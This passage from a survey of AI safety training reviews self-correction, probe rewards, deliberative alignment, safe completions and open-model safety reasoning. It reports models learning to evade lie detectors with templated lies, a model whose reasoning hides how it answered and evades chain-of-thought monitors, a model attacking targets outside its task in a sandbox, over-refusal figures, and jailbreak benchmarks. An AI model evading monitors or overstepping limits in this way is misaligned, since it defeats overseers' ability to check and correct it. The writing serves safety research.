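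The benefit of revision is smaller when SCoRe is compared with ordinary reinforcement learning on single attempts. A model trained that way reached 61.8% on its first attempt. SCoRe's second attempt was only 2.6 points better and required writing two answers.

The results for code were stronger. After SCoRe training, Gemini 1.0 Pro's accuracy on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, rose from 52.4% on the first attempt to 64.6% on the second. The model corrected wrong answers on 15.2% of problems and spoiled correct ones on 3.0%. Without the training, it gained 3 points. With 32 solutions per math problem, a majority vote over independent answers raised accuracy by 7.4 points, while writing 16 answers, revising each once and then voting raised it by 10.5. In Huang and colleagues' comparison, voting had beaten a debate between copies of a model, so training can change which method works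 better with the same amount of computation.

Reasoning models now do much of their revising inside the chain of thought, but Kang and colleagues found that they seldom turn a wrong first answer into a right one there. SCoRe also needs a program that can check answers during training. Such programs exist for math and code, but not for long answers about history or law.

### Probe scores as rewards

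In *Features as Rewards* (2026), Prasad, Watts and colleagues used probes to supply the missing check. They work at Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models. They applied their method, reinforcement learning from feature rewards (RLFR), to fabricated claims in long answers by Gemma-3-12B.

Gemini 2.5 Pro produced the training labels for the probes by picking out the checkable claims in Gemma's answers and looking them up on the web. One probe learned to find such claims, and another to estimate whether each was fabricated. When the second probe flags a claim, a separate prompt asks Gemma to maintain, retract or correct it. Two further probes, also trained on Gemini's judgments, score the retractions and corrections. The reward is that score multiplied by the original Gemma's ratings of whether the response is readable and relevant.

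After training, the complete system produced 58% fewer fabricated claims than the original model, with probes running while the model answered and the best of 32 attempts chosen for each repair. Prasad and colleagues attribute 35 of the 58 points to inserting repairs into the answer as the model wrote it, which led the model to fabricate less in the rest of the answer. They attribute another 13 points to the repairs themselves and 10 to the trained model fabricating less to begin with.

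Only the last part is a change in the model's ordinary answers. The untrained Gemma already achieved a reduction of roughly 31% with the same probes and inserted repairs. Most of the benefit therefore depends on extra processing for every answer, similar to the critique loop.

The trained model made an average of 63.4 checkable claims per answer, compared with 63.6 before, so it did not achieve its 10% by making fewer claims. Its scores on ten standard tests barely changed, apart from a drop from 69.2% to 67.2% on MMLU, and Gemini chose its answers over the original model's 50.9% of the time. The main weakness of the evaluation is that Gemini supplied both the training labels and the final grades, so any mistake it makes consistently would count as success. The researchers checked samples by hand to guard against this.

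The probes flagged 56% of the trained model's fabricated claims. Of these, the model corrected 22%, retracted 36%, and handled the other 42% badly. About one in seven flags was on a supported claim.

Prasad and colleagues also compared the probes with Gemma's own judgment. Among 256 possible repairs for each claim, the ones the probes chose had a success rate nearly 15 points higher than the ones Gemma chose by rating them from 1 to 10. The researchers conclude that Gemma ranks repairs better internally than it can express in words. Some of the difference must come from training, since the probes were trained on Gemini's labels and Gemma rated the repairs without that training.

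The strongest practical argument for the method is its low cost. The researchers estimate that 300 training steps with Gemini and web search as the grader would have cost at least $344,000, compared with about $3,800 for the probes.

### Whether the probe stays accurate

After training, a probe can also warn developers about a fabricated claim or a lie, but training against the probe could ruin it as a monitor. The LessWrong post *goodfire and training on interpretability* objected to an earlier Goodfire essay on the grounds that if developers penalize the bad thoughts a detector finds, the model may learn to have the same thoughts in a form the detector misses. The post acknowledges that Goodfire's approach differs from the usual case, but leaves open whether the difference is enough to avoid this problem.

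In RLFR, the reward comes from probes that read the activations of the original, frozen model as it processes the trained model's text, so the trained model cannot evade them by rearranging its own activations. Prasad and colleagues then tested the probes on the trained model's activations. Repairs selected using the probes were equally good with either model's activations, though this test used only one training run. Goodfire's *Features as Rewards*, a summary on the company's website, lists the probe's continued use as a monitor among the method's advantages.

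Even when the model that the probe reads is frozen, the trained model can still evade the probe by finding wording that misleads it. Cundy and Gleave (2025) showed this with Llama-3.1-8B in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*. They built 65,000 examples, each with background facts, a question, a truthful answer and a lie. In one example, a company's app has recommended unsuitable content to children. The finance chief asks whether anything unusual has happened in the app, and the lie is that nothing unusual has happened.

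A probe on the original model's activations served as the lie detector. Simulated low-cost raters preferred lies, as real raters might if the lies sounded better, unless the detector flagged them. An undetected lie earned a reward of 2, a truthful answer 1 and a detected lie −1, so a model could score highest by fooling the detector.

The result depended on how many lies the detector caught. With a form of reinforcement learning in which the model tries several answers to each prompt, training against a detector that caught less than about 70% of lies produced models that lied in more than 85% of their answers and almost always escaped detection. With a detector that caught 95%, the model lied in 8% of its answers. A stronger penalty for moving away from an honest starting model also kept models truthful. With a weaker penalty, the lies began to follow a fixed template that opened with "[Responding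 with caution]", wording that the detector apparently did not associate with lying.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) was safer. It trains a model on fixed pairs of preferred and rejected answers, so the model never tests its own answers against the detector. Lying stayed under 25% at realistic detector accuracies. Cundy and Gleave recommend detectors that catch more than 90% of lies, training that limits exploration, a strong constraint that keeps the model close to an honest one, and separate monitors not used in training.

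RLFR explores during training, which raises the risk that the model learns to evade its probes. But its reward doesn't favor fabrication, whereas Cundy and Gleave's raters preferred lies. The model therefore gains less from evading the probes, which may explain why they kept working.

Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, measured how training affects probes. They used Gemma-3-1B, a small model without safety training, which gave toxic replies to 23% of toxic comments. For each prompt, the original model wrote five replies, and either a probe or an ordinary text classifier chose the least and most toxic as a pair for DPO. Afterward, they tested both probes that had not been used in training and new probes trained on the fine-tuned model.

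| Pairs chosen by | Toxic replies (%) | Separate probes (AUROC) | New probes (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | 11 | 0.866 | 0.770 |
| One probe | 14 | 0.938 | 0.926 |
| Ten probes | 15 | 0.994 | 0.992 |

Training on the probe's choices left toxicity easier to detect than training on the text classifier's choices. Wehner and Fritz suggest that the model has to keep the distinction the probe uses to learn from pairs the probe has sorted. Training on the classifier's choices reduced toxicity the most, though 100 test prompts are too few to distinguish 11% from 14%. The results come from a single run, which they describe as noisy.

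They also tried a more direct method, adding the probe's score to the training loss as a penalty while the model learned from toxic comments. With this method, training can change the activations that the probe reads. The penalty reduced toxic replies only from 38% to 35%, and it lowered the AUROC of the probe used in training from 0.974 to 0.942. New probes reached 0.973, so the toxic content was still detectable in slightly different directions.

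Retraining the probe is an easy remedy for toxicity, because a text classifier can label new examples. It is harder for lies, because someone has to establish what is true before the examples can be labeled. Probe design may also matter. Wehner and Fritz cite work by Gupta and Jenner, who found that models learned to evade simple linear probes during reinforcement learning but not probes that use attention to weigh different tokens. Goodfire's probes use attention.

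## Teaching OpenAI's o-series models to reason over safety rules

*Deliberative Alignment* (Guan, Joglekar and colleagues, 2024) describes how OpenAI used the method of that name to train its o-series models, which write a chain of thought before answering. The method includes the safety rules in the assistant's training examples, unlike Constitutional AI, which leaves its principles out.

The method started from a gap between what o1 models knew and what they did. When Guan and colleagues showed them OpenAI's safety policies, the models could often work out how to respond to a risky request. Leaving the policies in every prompt would have slowed down answers to harmless questions, which are most of what users ask, because the model would have to reason over pages of rules each time. A model that follows instructions imperfectly could also overlook the relevant rule. The researchers therefore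 trained the model to remember the rules and to notice when one applies.

OpenAI's summary of the method, *Deliberative alignment* (2024), attributes many safety failures to earlier training that required models to answer instantly and to infer the rules from large numbers of labeled examples.

Unused knowledge explains only part of this gap. A model can learn from ordinary text that forging documents is wrong, but not that OpenAI wants a refusal to be a one-sentence apology. Deliberative alignment gets the model to use judgment it already has and also teaches it rules it could not have known, and the results combine both effects.

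### From specification to training data

OpenAI's safety specification has a content policy for each category of risk, such as violence, self-harm, illicit behavior, and regulated advice (such as medical or legal). Each policy defines its terms and specifies which requests the model should answer, which it should refuse, and which need a "safe completion", a limited answer for cases where both full compliance and a flat refusal could do harm. The policy on illicit behavior, for instance, allows a historical description of a crime but not instructions for committing one. Style guidelines set the wording for each kind of response. Under the 2024 guidelines, a refusal contained only a brief apology and a brief statement that the model could not help.

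Training begins with a reasoning model trained to be helpful but not yet trained for safety. The researchers collect prompts, each tagged with a safety category, and add to each one the detailed policy for its category, summaries of the other policies, and an instruction to cite the relevant passages. The model then writes a chain of thought and an answer. Guan and colleagues found that models attended to the relevant rules more reliably with this tailored version of the specification than with the full text.

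Another reasoning model, the judge, also gets the tailored specification and scores each chain of thought and answer. It scores every example several times, and the researchers keep the lowest score because any single reading may miss a problem. For example, scores of 9, 9 and 2 out of 10 average 6.7, which might let the example through, but the minimum of 2 would not. Some prompts come with a label for the ideal response, written by a person or an AI and sometimes wrong. The researchers present this label to the judge as another AI's opinion and ask whether it agrees.

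The researchers then delete the specification from the prompts and fine-tune the model on the highest-scoring examples. Each prompt now contains only the user's request, but the reasoning that follows cites the rules, so the model has to learn to recall them. No person writes any of the reasoning or answers.

In the reinforcement learning stage, the model answers more safety prompts and the judge scores the answers against the specification. This time the judge does not see the chain of thought. If it did, the model could raise its score by writing reasoning that looks good, whether or not that reasoning produced the answer. Guan and colleagues hid it to reduce the chance of encouraging deceptive reasoning.

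This precaution covers only reinforcement learning. During fine-tuning, the model learns directly from chains of thought that the judge has approved. Citing the right rule is partly a trained habit, so a citation is weaker evidence of how the model reached its answer. OpenAI used the fine-tuning stage for all its o-series models and added the judge's reward for o1 and o3-mini.

### An encoded request

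Guan and colleagues illustrate the result with a message in ROT13, a cipher that shifts each letter thirteen places. The user asks how an adult website can take payments that the police can't trace, and tells the model to answer without printing the decoded message. In its chain of thought, o1 decodes the text, notes that the user wants to avoid the police, recalls that the policy forbids helping with wrongdoing, and concludes that the encoding is a trick. It then refuses in one sentence.

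After o1 decodes the request, it can judge the plain words instead of the cipher. This may help with disguises like those that hid the harmfulness signal in Chua and colleagues' tests. OpenAI chose this single transcript as an example, so it shows how recognition can lead to refusal but not how often.

### GPT-4o and o1 compared

The table gives scores from 0 to 1 for GPT-4o, an earlier OpenAI model that answers without a chain of thought, and for three o-series models. Higher is better in every row.

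| Test | GPT-4o | o1-preview | o1 | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No disallowed content, difficult real requests | 0.80 | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| Resisting jailbreaks (StrongREJECT) | 0.37 | 0.66 | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Style: refusals | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| Style: safe completions on self-harm | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.92 | 0.87 |
| Style: safe completions on regulated advice | 0.28 | 0.04 | 0.65 | 0.35 |
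| Answering harmless requests (XSTest) | 0.88 | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| Translating or rewriting the user's own text | 0.28 | 0.72 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Answering other requests that OpenAI allows | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.83 |

Jailbreaks are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. StrongREJECT, a public benchmark, rewrites each of 60 forbidden requests with 35 jailbreak techniques. The score in the table covers only the most effective 10% of techniques for each request. Most of the others fail even against GPT-4o. Human reviewers rated the answers to all 2,100 prompts from 1 (no help) to 5 (full help), and the average was 1.34 for GPT-4o and 1.02 for o1.

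The reviewers also gave o1 0.92 against the strongest attacks, close to the automatic score of 0.88. But they gave 0.90 to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was not a reasoning model, so a model can resist these attacks without deliberative alignment. o1 stood out by resisting them while rarely refusing harmless requests. It scored 0.93 on XSTest, and the only outside model to beat it, Gemini 1.5 Flash at 0.94, scored 0.05 on StrongREJECT.

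The self-harm scores measure adherence to OpenAI's guidelines on wording and content, so they do not show that GPT-4o mishandled 96% of messages from people in distress. OpenAI had rewritten those guidelines between the releases of o1-preview and o1, and neither GPT-4o nor o1-preview had trained on the new version. o1-preview scored 0.01 even though OpenAI had already trained it with the first stage of deliberative alignment. The jump to 0.92 is good evidence that the method can teach a detailed new rule, but weak evidence that it improves a model's care for people in distress. The method was less successful on regulated advice, where the guidelines are more complex. o1 still departed from them about a third of the time, and o3-mini about two thirds.

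The over-refusal results are also mixed. o1 does better than GPT-4o on all three tests, especially on requests to translate or rewrite text that the model would not be allowed to write from scratch. But o1 needlessly refused 7% of the XSTest prompts, up from about 2% for o1-preview, though it also resisted jailbreaks better than o1-preview.

All these comparisons come from OpenAI, which also wrote several of the tests. For disallowed content, it used an automatic grader with access to OpenAI's policies. The grader's scores measure agreement with those policies as another model interprets them, and the grader may make the same mistakes as the judge used in training. The o-series models reason before every answer and had different general training from GPT-4o, so the gap between GPT-4o and o1 doesn't isolate the effect of deliberative alignment.

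Guan and colleagues ran a more informative test within a single model, varying how much computation o1 spent on its chain of thought. With more computation, o1 did better on StrongREJECT and on the style of regulated advice, while its other scores hardly changed. The two tasks that improved are among the harder ones, which fits the researchers' view that some safety failures happen because the model has too little time to reason.

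### Which parts of the training matter

To measure the effect of each stage, Guan and colleagues trained versions of a smaller model, o1-mini, in a reduced set-up, with safety data in both stages, only in fine-tuning, only in reinforcement learning, or in neither. The version with safety data in both stages did much better on disallowed content, style and jailbreaks than the version with none, and the other two fell in between, so each stage contributes something. Safety training also increased over-refusal in this experiment, so o1's improvement over GPT-4o on both jailbreaks and over-refusal may be due in large part to other differences between those models.

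The researchers also tried skipping safety training and putting the specification in the prompt at deployment. This did worse than full deliberative alignment, and in many cases worse than fine-tuning alone. It did especially badly on style. They conclude that training the rules into a model is more reliable than supplying them in the prompt.

The comparison was uneven, though, because the trained model had learned from the detailed policies and the untrained model got only summaries. The detailed policies run to 5,000–10,000 tokens each and together exceed what the model can read at once, so they could not all go in the prompt. A fairer baseline would first classify the request and then supply the detailed policy for that category, as the researchers did when they generated their training data. They note that the category is unknown at deployment, but a classifier could estimate it, though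 it would sometimes be wrong and the detailed policy would make the prompt longer.

The experiments also don't include a model trained on the same answers without the reasoning, or with reasoning that never mentions the rules. Without these comparisons, we cannot tell how much of the benefit comes from recalling the specification and how much from good examples of when to refuse. The next section covers related tests that independent teams have run on open models.

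Guan and colleagues checked whether the model cites the right rules. They extracted every sentence in the chain of thought that contained a word such as "policy" or "allowed", and another model matched each one to a category of the specification. The table gives the share of prompts for which the chain of thought referred to the correct category.

| Ideal response | No safety training | Deliberative alignment |
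|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 0.27 | 0.75 |
| Safe completion | 0.21 | 0.91 |
| Full answer | 0.09 | 0.54 |

The 0.54 is not a concern, because the model often doesn't need a rule to answer a harmless request. The untrained model had never seen the specification, but it already raised the right kind of objection in roughly a quarter of the cases that called for refusal, presumably because of its pretraining. The matching was generous, so a remark that illegal content is not allowed counted as a reference to the policy on illicit behavior. Deliberative alignment made such objections about three times as common, but the scores only measure whether the model mentioned a rule.

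### Requests unlike the safety training

Rules should help a model most on prompts unlike its training examples. To test this, Guan and colleagues removed all encoded and non-English prompts from the safety data for one version of o1-mini and compared it with a version trained on all the safety data.

In the encoding test, a model succeeded on a forbidden request only if it refused every encoded variant. The version trained without encoded examples succeeded on 97% of 250 requests, the fully trained version on 95%, and a version with no safety training on 65%. On jailbreaks translated into other languages, the three refused 69%, 68% and 44%, respectively. Leaving out the relevant examples therefore caused no measurable drop in refusals.

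This is good evidence that the training carries over to new forms of request, with some qualifications. Both versions had seen encoded and foreign-language text in pretraining and other training, so they only had to apply familiar rules to text they could already read. About three in ten of the translated jailbreaks still succeeded. Because no version received ordinary safety training without reasoning, the experiment cannot show that the reasoning made the behavior carry over.

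### From refusing requests to limiting answers

In 2025, OpenAI kept the method but changed what it rewards. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) explains the change with two prompts to o3, the successor to o1. Both ask for the same technical figures for setting off a small pyrotechnic charge from a distance. o3 fully answered the prompt that reads like an engineering exercise, but it cited its policy and refused the one that begins by asking how to light the charge. It had judged the prompts by the user's apparent intent, which is easy to hide, rather than by what its answer would make possible.

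Yuan and colleagues' training follows deliberative alignment through the fine-tuning stage, except that the model chooses among a full answer, a safe completion that stays general, and a refusal that explains itself and suggests alternatives. That last option reverses the 2024 guidelines, which told the model to add nothing to a refusal. OpenAI also rewrote its policy on illicit behavior to ask whether an answer would make harm materially easier. In reinforcement learning, judges see the prompt and the final answer and score its safety *s* and its helpfulness *h*, both from 0 to 1. The reward is

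*r* = *h* · *s*.

Suppose a user asks how car thieves operate, which the new policy lets the model answer only in broad outline. A step-by-step guide might score 0.9 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, and multiplying the two gives a reward of 0. A bare refusal might score 0.1 and 1, for a reward of 0.1, and a general overview might score 0.6 and 1, for a reward of 0.6. But an overview with a few details too many might score 0.9 and 0.7, for a reward of 0.63, which is higher than the reward for the fully compliant overview. Yuan and colleagues say they aim to maximize helpfulness while strictly keeping to the policy, but multiplying the scores can reward the model for giving up a little safety to be more helpful, unless the judge penalizes small violations heavily.

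The safe-completion evaluation isolates the effect of safety training better than the comparison of GPT-4o with o1, because one pair of models, similar to o4-mini, differed only in that training. The researchers tested the pair on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. The safe-completion model was safer on dual-use prompts, which have both legitimate and harmful uses, and about equally safe on the rest.

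Human reviewers, who did not see OpenAI's policies, compared answers to 2,000 prompts about illicit behavior. They rated 90% of the safe-completion model's answers safe, compared with 87% of the refusal-trained model's. They found the safe-completion model more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained model more helpful in 30%. The gap was similar between GPT-5 and o3, which also differ in many other ways. Reviewers rated 90% of GPT-5's answers and 85% of o3's safe, and found GPT-5 more helpful in 56% of comparisons and o3 in 32%.

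The automatic helpfulness scores favor the new method by design, because a bare refusal scores 1 on the four-point scale and a refusal with useful safety information scores 2 or more. The safe-completion model gained more than a full point on malicious prompts, and much of that gain must come from replacing one-line refusals with longer ones. The severity findings are more useful to a developer. On 620 prompts related to biological risk, 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe answers could cause moderate or high harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's.

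The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), on OpenAI's flagship model, uses the safe completion rate as its primary metric for difficult requests. Astra scored at least as well as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on every safety evaluation and refused fewer harmless requests. OpenAI says it taught Astra its Model Spec, a published document on how its models should behave, through many varied examples of the principles in use, and that reasoning helps its models follow such policies. These descriptions are too general to show how much of the 2024 procedure remains. OpenAI has also applied deliberative alignment to covert actions by o3 and o4-mini, and a later section covers that work.

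### Checking whether the rules guide the answer

Guan and colleagues hoped that reasoning would make models "right for the right reasons". Developers can use refusal rates to check whether a model is right, but to learn its reasons they have relied on reading its chain of thought, usually with another model as the monitor. Chain-of-thought monitorability is how well a monitor can tell from that text what the model is doing, such as whether it is breaking a rule. In mid-2025, several OpenAI researchers co-signed a paper that called this oversight valuable but "fragile", Gizmodo reports.

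OpenAI found that Astra is substantially less monitorable than its earlier models. In each test, Astra performs a task and a monitor answers a question about what Astra did. Some tests add something to the prompt, such as a hint, to see whether the monitor can detect its influence. Most of the decline came from Astra writing shorter chains of thought, some of them nearly empty. The difference from GPT-5.6 Sol narrowed when the researchers compared texts of equal length.

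The difference remained in two tests, one on destructive actions and one on health questions that involve a patient's opinion. The added material changed Astra's answers, but its chain of thought contained a rationale that looked independent of that material. However, on the health questions, Astra's final answers acknowledged the influence more often than GPT-5.6 Sol's did.

Such rationales are a particular problem for deliberative alignment. If Astra refuses a request and cites the correct rule in its reasoning, the rule may have led to the refusal, or Astra may have recognized the request as one to refuse before it wrote anything and then cited the rule because it was trained to. The text looks the same in both cases. When Astra writes almost nothing, a monitor has almost no text to check, and a measure like the 2024 count of correctly cited policies would reveal little.

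When OpenAI switched off written reasoning, Astra could also complete a far wider range of tasks than earlier models could. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) suggests that the length of task a model can manage this way may have grown about tenfold.

Astra also has more control over the text of its chain of thought than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good*, published in March 2026, described poor control as reassuring because a model that cannot shape its reasoning cannot easily hide anything in it. Six months later, when chains of thought ran to 750–1,250 tokens, GPT-5.5 followed instructions about their form or content only 1.7% of the time. GPT-5.6 Sol managed 16.1%, and Astra reached 60.9%. When told not to think about a history question, Astra described sunlight on a wooden desk and then gave the correct answer,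 so its chain of thought did not show how it reached that answer.

OpenAI is fairly confident that it put no significant direct pressure on Astra's chain of thought by grading it. If so, hiding the reasoning from the judge, as Guan and colleagues did in 2024, is not enough to keep reasoning monitorable. Rewarding answers can still change the reasoning indirectly, because the same weights produce both.

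OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) traces some of the causes. Base models that predict text better, and some changes in architecture, let models do more without written reasoning, while reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can give them more control over that reasoning. Deliberative alignment uses both of these training methods, but neither is unique to it, so the findings do not single it out as a cause. The researchers call their two measures imperfect proxies, but still expect models to become harder to monitor as they become more capable.

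The newest model fits that forecast. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra evades chain-of-thought monitoring better than GPT-6 Astra in some tests. OpenAI also found that the model had become less resistant to jailbreaks, and adjusted its refusals of high-risk requests in response.

Most of the evidence that Astra can evade monitors comes from tests in which OpenAI told it to do so. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra breaks safety restrictions less often than GPT-5.6 Sol, but concludes that OpenAI needs ways to audit models beyond reading the chain of thought. One alternative under study is activation monitoring, which would use probes like those in earlier sections.

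Even when a model's readable chain of thought includes rules, the model may not follow them. AISI gave Astra hard cybersecurity tasks in a simulated environment where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. In a subset of runs chosen because they were likely to tempt it out of bounds, Astra considered the limits of its task in every chain of thought, but still often attacked targets outside them. Astra also frequently suspected, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so AISI could not say whether it would do the same to real systems.

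The same experiment suggests that developers can check a rule's effect without reading the model's reasoning, by changing the rule and seeing whether the behavior changes. When the instructions did not mention internet access, Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs. When they ruled it out more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500. The rule in the prompt clearly affected its actions, whatever its chain of thought contained. For rules learned in training, this check takes more work because developers would have to retrain the model with a rule altered or removed. Guan and colleagues report no such experiment. They could also have edited the recalled rule partway through o1's reasoning, much as Okcu and colleagues edited their agent's, to see whether the answer changed to match.

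Such checks still depend on a model behaving in a test as it would in use. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that in 50.6% of samples at the highest reasoning setting, Astra mentioned that it might be under evaluation. Apollo therefore gave little weight to the low rates of misbehavior it observed.

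## Safety reasoning in open-weight models

OpenAI publishes neither the weights of its o-series models nor their full reasoning, so outsiders cannot repeat Guan and colleagues' experiments. Outsiders can run their own experiments on open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Many of these experiments use the R1 distillations, models of 1.5 to 70 billion parameters that DeepSeek trained to imitate the reasoning of its much larger R1. R1-7B, built from a Qwen model, and R1-8B, built from a Llama model, appear repeatedly below.

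### Recognizing harm and complying anyway

Because these models write out their reasoning, a reader can sometimes see the knowing-doing gap within a single answer. In a role-play prompt, the user gives the model a character or a fictional scene and places a harmful request inside it. *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* (2026) cites Qin and colleagues (2026), who show that models can comply with such requests even when their reasoning acknowledges the risk. If this happens often, teaching a model to think about safety does not help much, because its reasoning already contains the right judgment.

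In other cases the risk never comes up in the reasoning, although the model would recognize it if asked. *R1-ACT* (In et al., 2025) tested R1-7B and R1-8B on 50 harmful and 50 harmless prompts from WildJailbreak, a collection of requests that includes disguised harmful ones. One test asked the models whether each prompt had harmful intent. The other started the model's reasoning with a sentence that stopped just before a verdict and compared the probabilities of "benign" and "harmful" as the next word. The R1 models did about as well on both tests as ordinary chat models from the Llama and Qwen families. But when they were sent harmful requests to answer, R1-7B complied with 74.4% of 310 from StrongREJECT and 86.0% of 250 from WildJailbreak, and R1-8B complied with 75.7% and 89.6%.

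In and colleagues blame the way reasoning models learn, which puts solving the task ahead of everything else. Their sample transcripts fit this explanation. When asked how to avoid a drunk-driving conviction, R1-7B immediately began working out a method. The evidence that the models recognize harmful requests is thinner, since it comes from 100 prompts and mainly shows that reasoning training did not erase an ability that chat models have.

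If a model can recognize harmful requests but doesn't use that knowledge, a reminder should help. Before each request, In and colleagues added a short instruction telling the model to decide whether the request was harmful or benign before responding. Averaged over the two test sets, compliance with harmful requests fell from 80.2% to 54.6% in R1-7B and from 82.7% to 51.0% in R1-8B. These figures do not show whether the models misjudged the requests they still complied with, or judged them correctly and complied anyway, as in the role-play cases.

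### Training a harm check into the reasoning

R1-ACT, the method the paper is named after, trains the model to make the check routinely. In each training example, the model restates the request, judges in one sentence whether it is harmful, and only then works on a solution. If the request is harmful, the reasoning ends with a fixed sentence. The training set has 900 harmful and 100 harmless examples according to In and colleagues, while *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports 859 and 100. Fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter model on these examples took 90 minutes on one GPU.

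GPT-4o wrote the verdicts in the training examples, so the method could be teaching the models new judgments as well as getting them to use their own. But a thousand short examples are probably too few to teach much about harm, which supports the researchers' interpretation that the models are using their own judgments.

They also trained models on refusals without any reasoning about harm, a comparison that Guan and colleagues left out. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests fulfilled (averaged over three test sets), the percentage of harmless XSTest prompts answered, and the average score on four math and coding tests.

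| Training | Harmful fulfilled: R1-7B | R1-8B | XSTest answered: R1-7B | R1-8B | Math and code: R1-7B | R1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.2 | 79.4 | 99.6 | 99.6 | 72.6 | 58.1 |
| Refusals only | 3.3 | 2.1 | 54.8 | 65.2 | 55.8 | 54.1 |
| Refusals with harm check | 4.1 | 7.8 | 22.4 | 25.2 | 69.8 | 58.7 |
| Harm check and 100 harmless examples | 17.1 | 9.8 | 69.6 | 88.0 | 69.5 | 59.8 |

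Training on refusals alone produced the lowest compliance, so the models did not need to reason about harm to refuse. The harm check preserved skill at math and code, especially in R1-7B. It did not make the models more discerning, because with the check but no harmless examples they answered fewer than about a quarter of the XSTest prompts. Adding 100 harmless examples fixed most of this excessive refusal. In and colleagues did not train a version with harmless examples and no harm check, so the benefit of the check in the final recipe is uncertain.

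They also compared R1-ACT with STAR-1, an open imitation of deliberative alignment that trains on 1,000 examples of reasoning over written policies. When Llama-3.1-8B judged whether a model had complied, R1-ACT was safer on average at all four model sizes, from 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. When GPT-4o judged whether the answer was unsafe, STAR-1 was safer at three of the four. For example, R1-8B's compliance rate was 17.5% with STAR-1 and 9.8% with R1-ACT, while its rate of unsafe answers was 4.7% with STAR-1 and 6.9% with R1-ACT.

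One of the paper's transcripts suggests a reason. Asked for geographical details to make an earthquake hoax convincing, the STAR-1 model decided to explain Japan's real seismic risks instead. In and colleagues list this as a failure, but OpenAI's later safe-completion training would reward something like it. A judge scoring compliance and a judge scoring harm can disagree about such answers.

The mistakes that remain after R1-ACT training often start when the model misjudges whether a request is harmful and then acts on that judgment. The trained R1-7B called a dangerous home chemistry question framed as educational "not harmful" and answered it. It called a question about killing a Python process "potentially harmful" and refused.

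### Distilling safety reasoning from larger models

In OpenAI's procedure, a model learns from reasoning written by a model of its own kind that could see the rules. Open-weight developers often train a weaker model, the student, to imitate such reasoning from a stronger one, the teacher. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2026) tested all 42 pairings of seven teachers and six students. The teachers were six R1 distillations and Alibaba's QwQ-32B, and the students were chat models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters that did not reason before answering.

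The rest followed OpenAI's procedure, with training prompts drawn from a set of about 41,000 covering eight kinds of harm as well as harmless requests. Llama Guard 3 filtered the teachers' answers, and its classifications also served as the reward for some students that were trained further with reinforcement learning.

The larger teachers gave safer answers on the training prompts, but their students were not reliably safer. On DAN, a collection of jailbreaks that people have used in practice, Qwen2.5-7B gave harmful answers to 18.8% of the prompts when its teacher was R1-1.5B and to 33.0% when its teacher was the 32-billion-parameter R1 distillation. However, the student trained with the smaller teacher solved only 24.0% of the GSM8K math problems, compared with 76.7% for the other. A student that has lost so much ability may also write fewer answers that are good enough to count as harmful.

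Distillation made some students less safe. After Llama-3.2-1B learned from the 14-billion-parameter R1 distillation, its attack success rate rose from 21.0% to 30.6% on DAN, from 18.7% to 44.1% on WildJailbreak and from 24.9% to 35.1% on StrongREJECT. The same teacher cut Qwen2.5-0.5B's rates from 43–55% to 11–16%. Neither the teacher's size nor its own safety predicts the outcome, so developers have to test each pairing.

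### Choosing among eight answers

Pathmanathan and Huang then sampled eight answers to every harmful prompt. Many prompts that got a harmful answer the first time got safe answers in more than half of the samples. The student models had learned to reason about safety, but their reasoning led to a safe answer on some attempts and not on others.

Suppose a model answers a certain prompt harmfully 30% of the time. If it writes eight answers, the chance that more than half are harmful is only about 6%, so a good method for choosing among them could make the model much safer. But the chance that at least one is harmful is about 94%, so a user who can resubmit the request will usually get a harmful answer. An attack success rate measured on single answers does not reflect this.

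To exploit this variation, a developer needs a signal that separates safe answers from harmful ones without an outside judge. For math problems, developers often pick the answer the model is most certain of. Here that made safety much worse, so the students must often have been more certain of their harmful answers. Pathmanathan and Huang instead compared each student with the model it had been before distillation. They ran the prompt and a finished answer through both models and measured the cosine similarity between the two models' activations at the last token.

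Harmful answers tended to have higher similarity. The researchers infer that these answers reflect the original model's habits, which persist under the new reasoning. Their rule therefore picks the answer with the lowest similarity, where training has changed the model most.

The table gives the average change from a single answer to the chosen one, before any reinforcement learning. All figures are relative, so a 30% reduction lowers an attack success rate from 20% to 14%.

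| How the answer is chosen | DAN | WildJailbreak | StrongREJECT | GSM8K accuracy | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | +1.5% | −0.3% | +2.6% | −1.6% | −1.0% |
| Highest certainty | +46.2% | +75.5% | +87.2% | +6.0% | −5.8% |
| Greatest KL divergence from original | −19.1% | −17.0% | −31.9% | −29.8% | −36.4% |
| Lowest similarity, layer 12 | −28.2% | −31.3% | −35.4% | −7.6% | −11.4% |
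| Lowest similarity, best layer | −42.2% | −47.5% | −56.3% | +7.8% | +17.6% |

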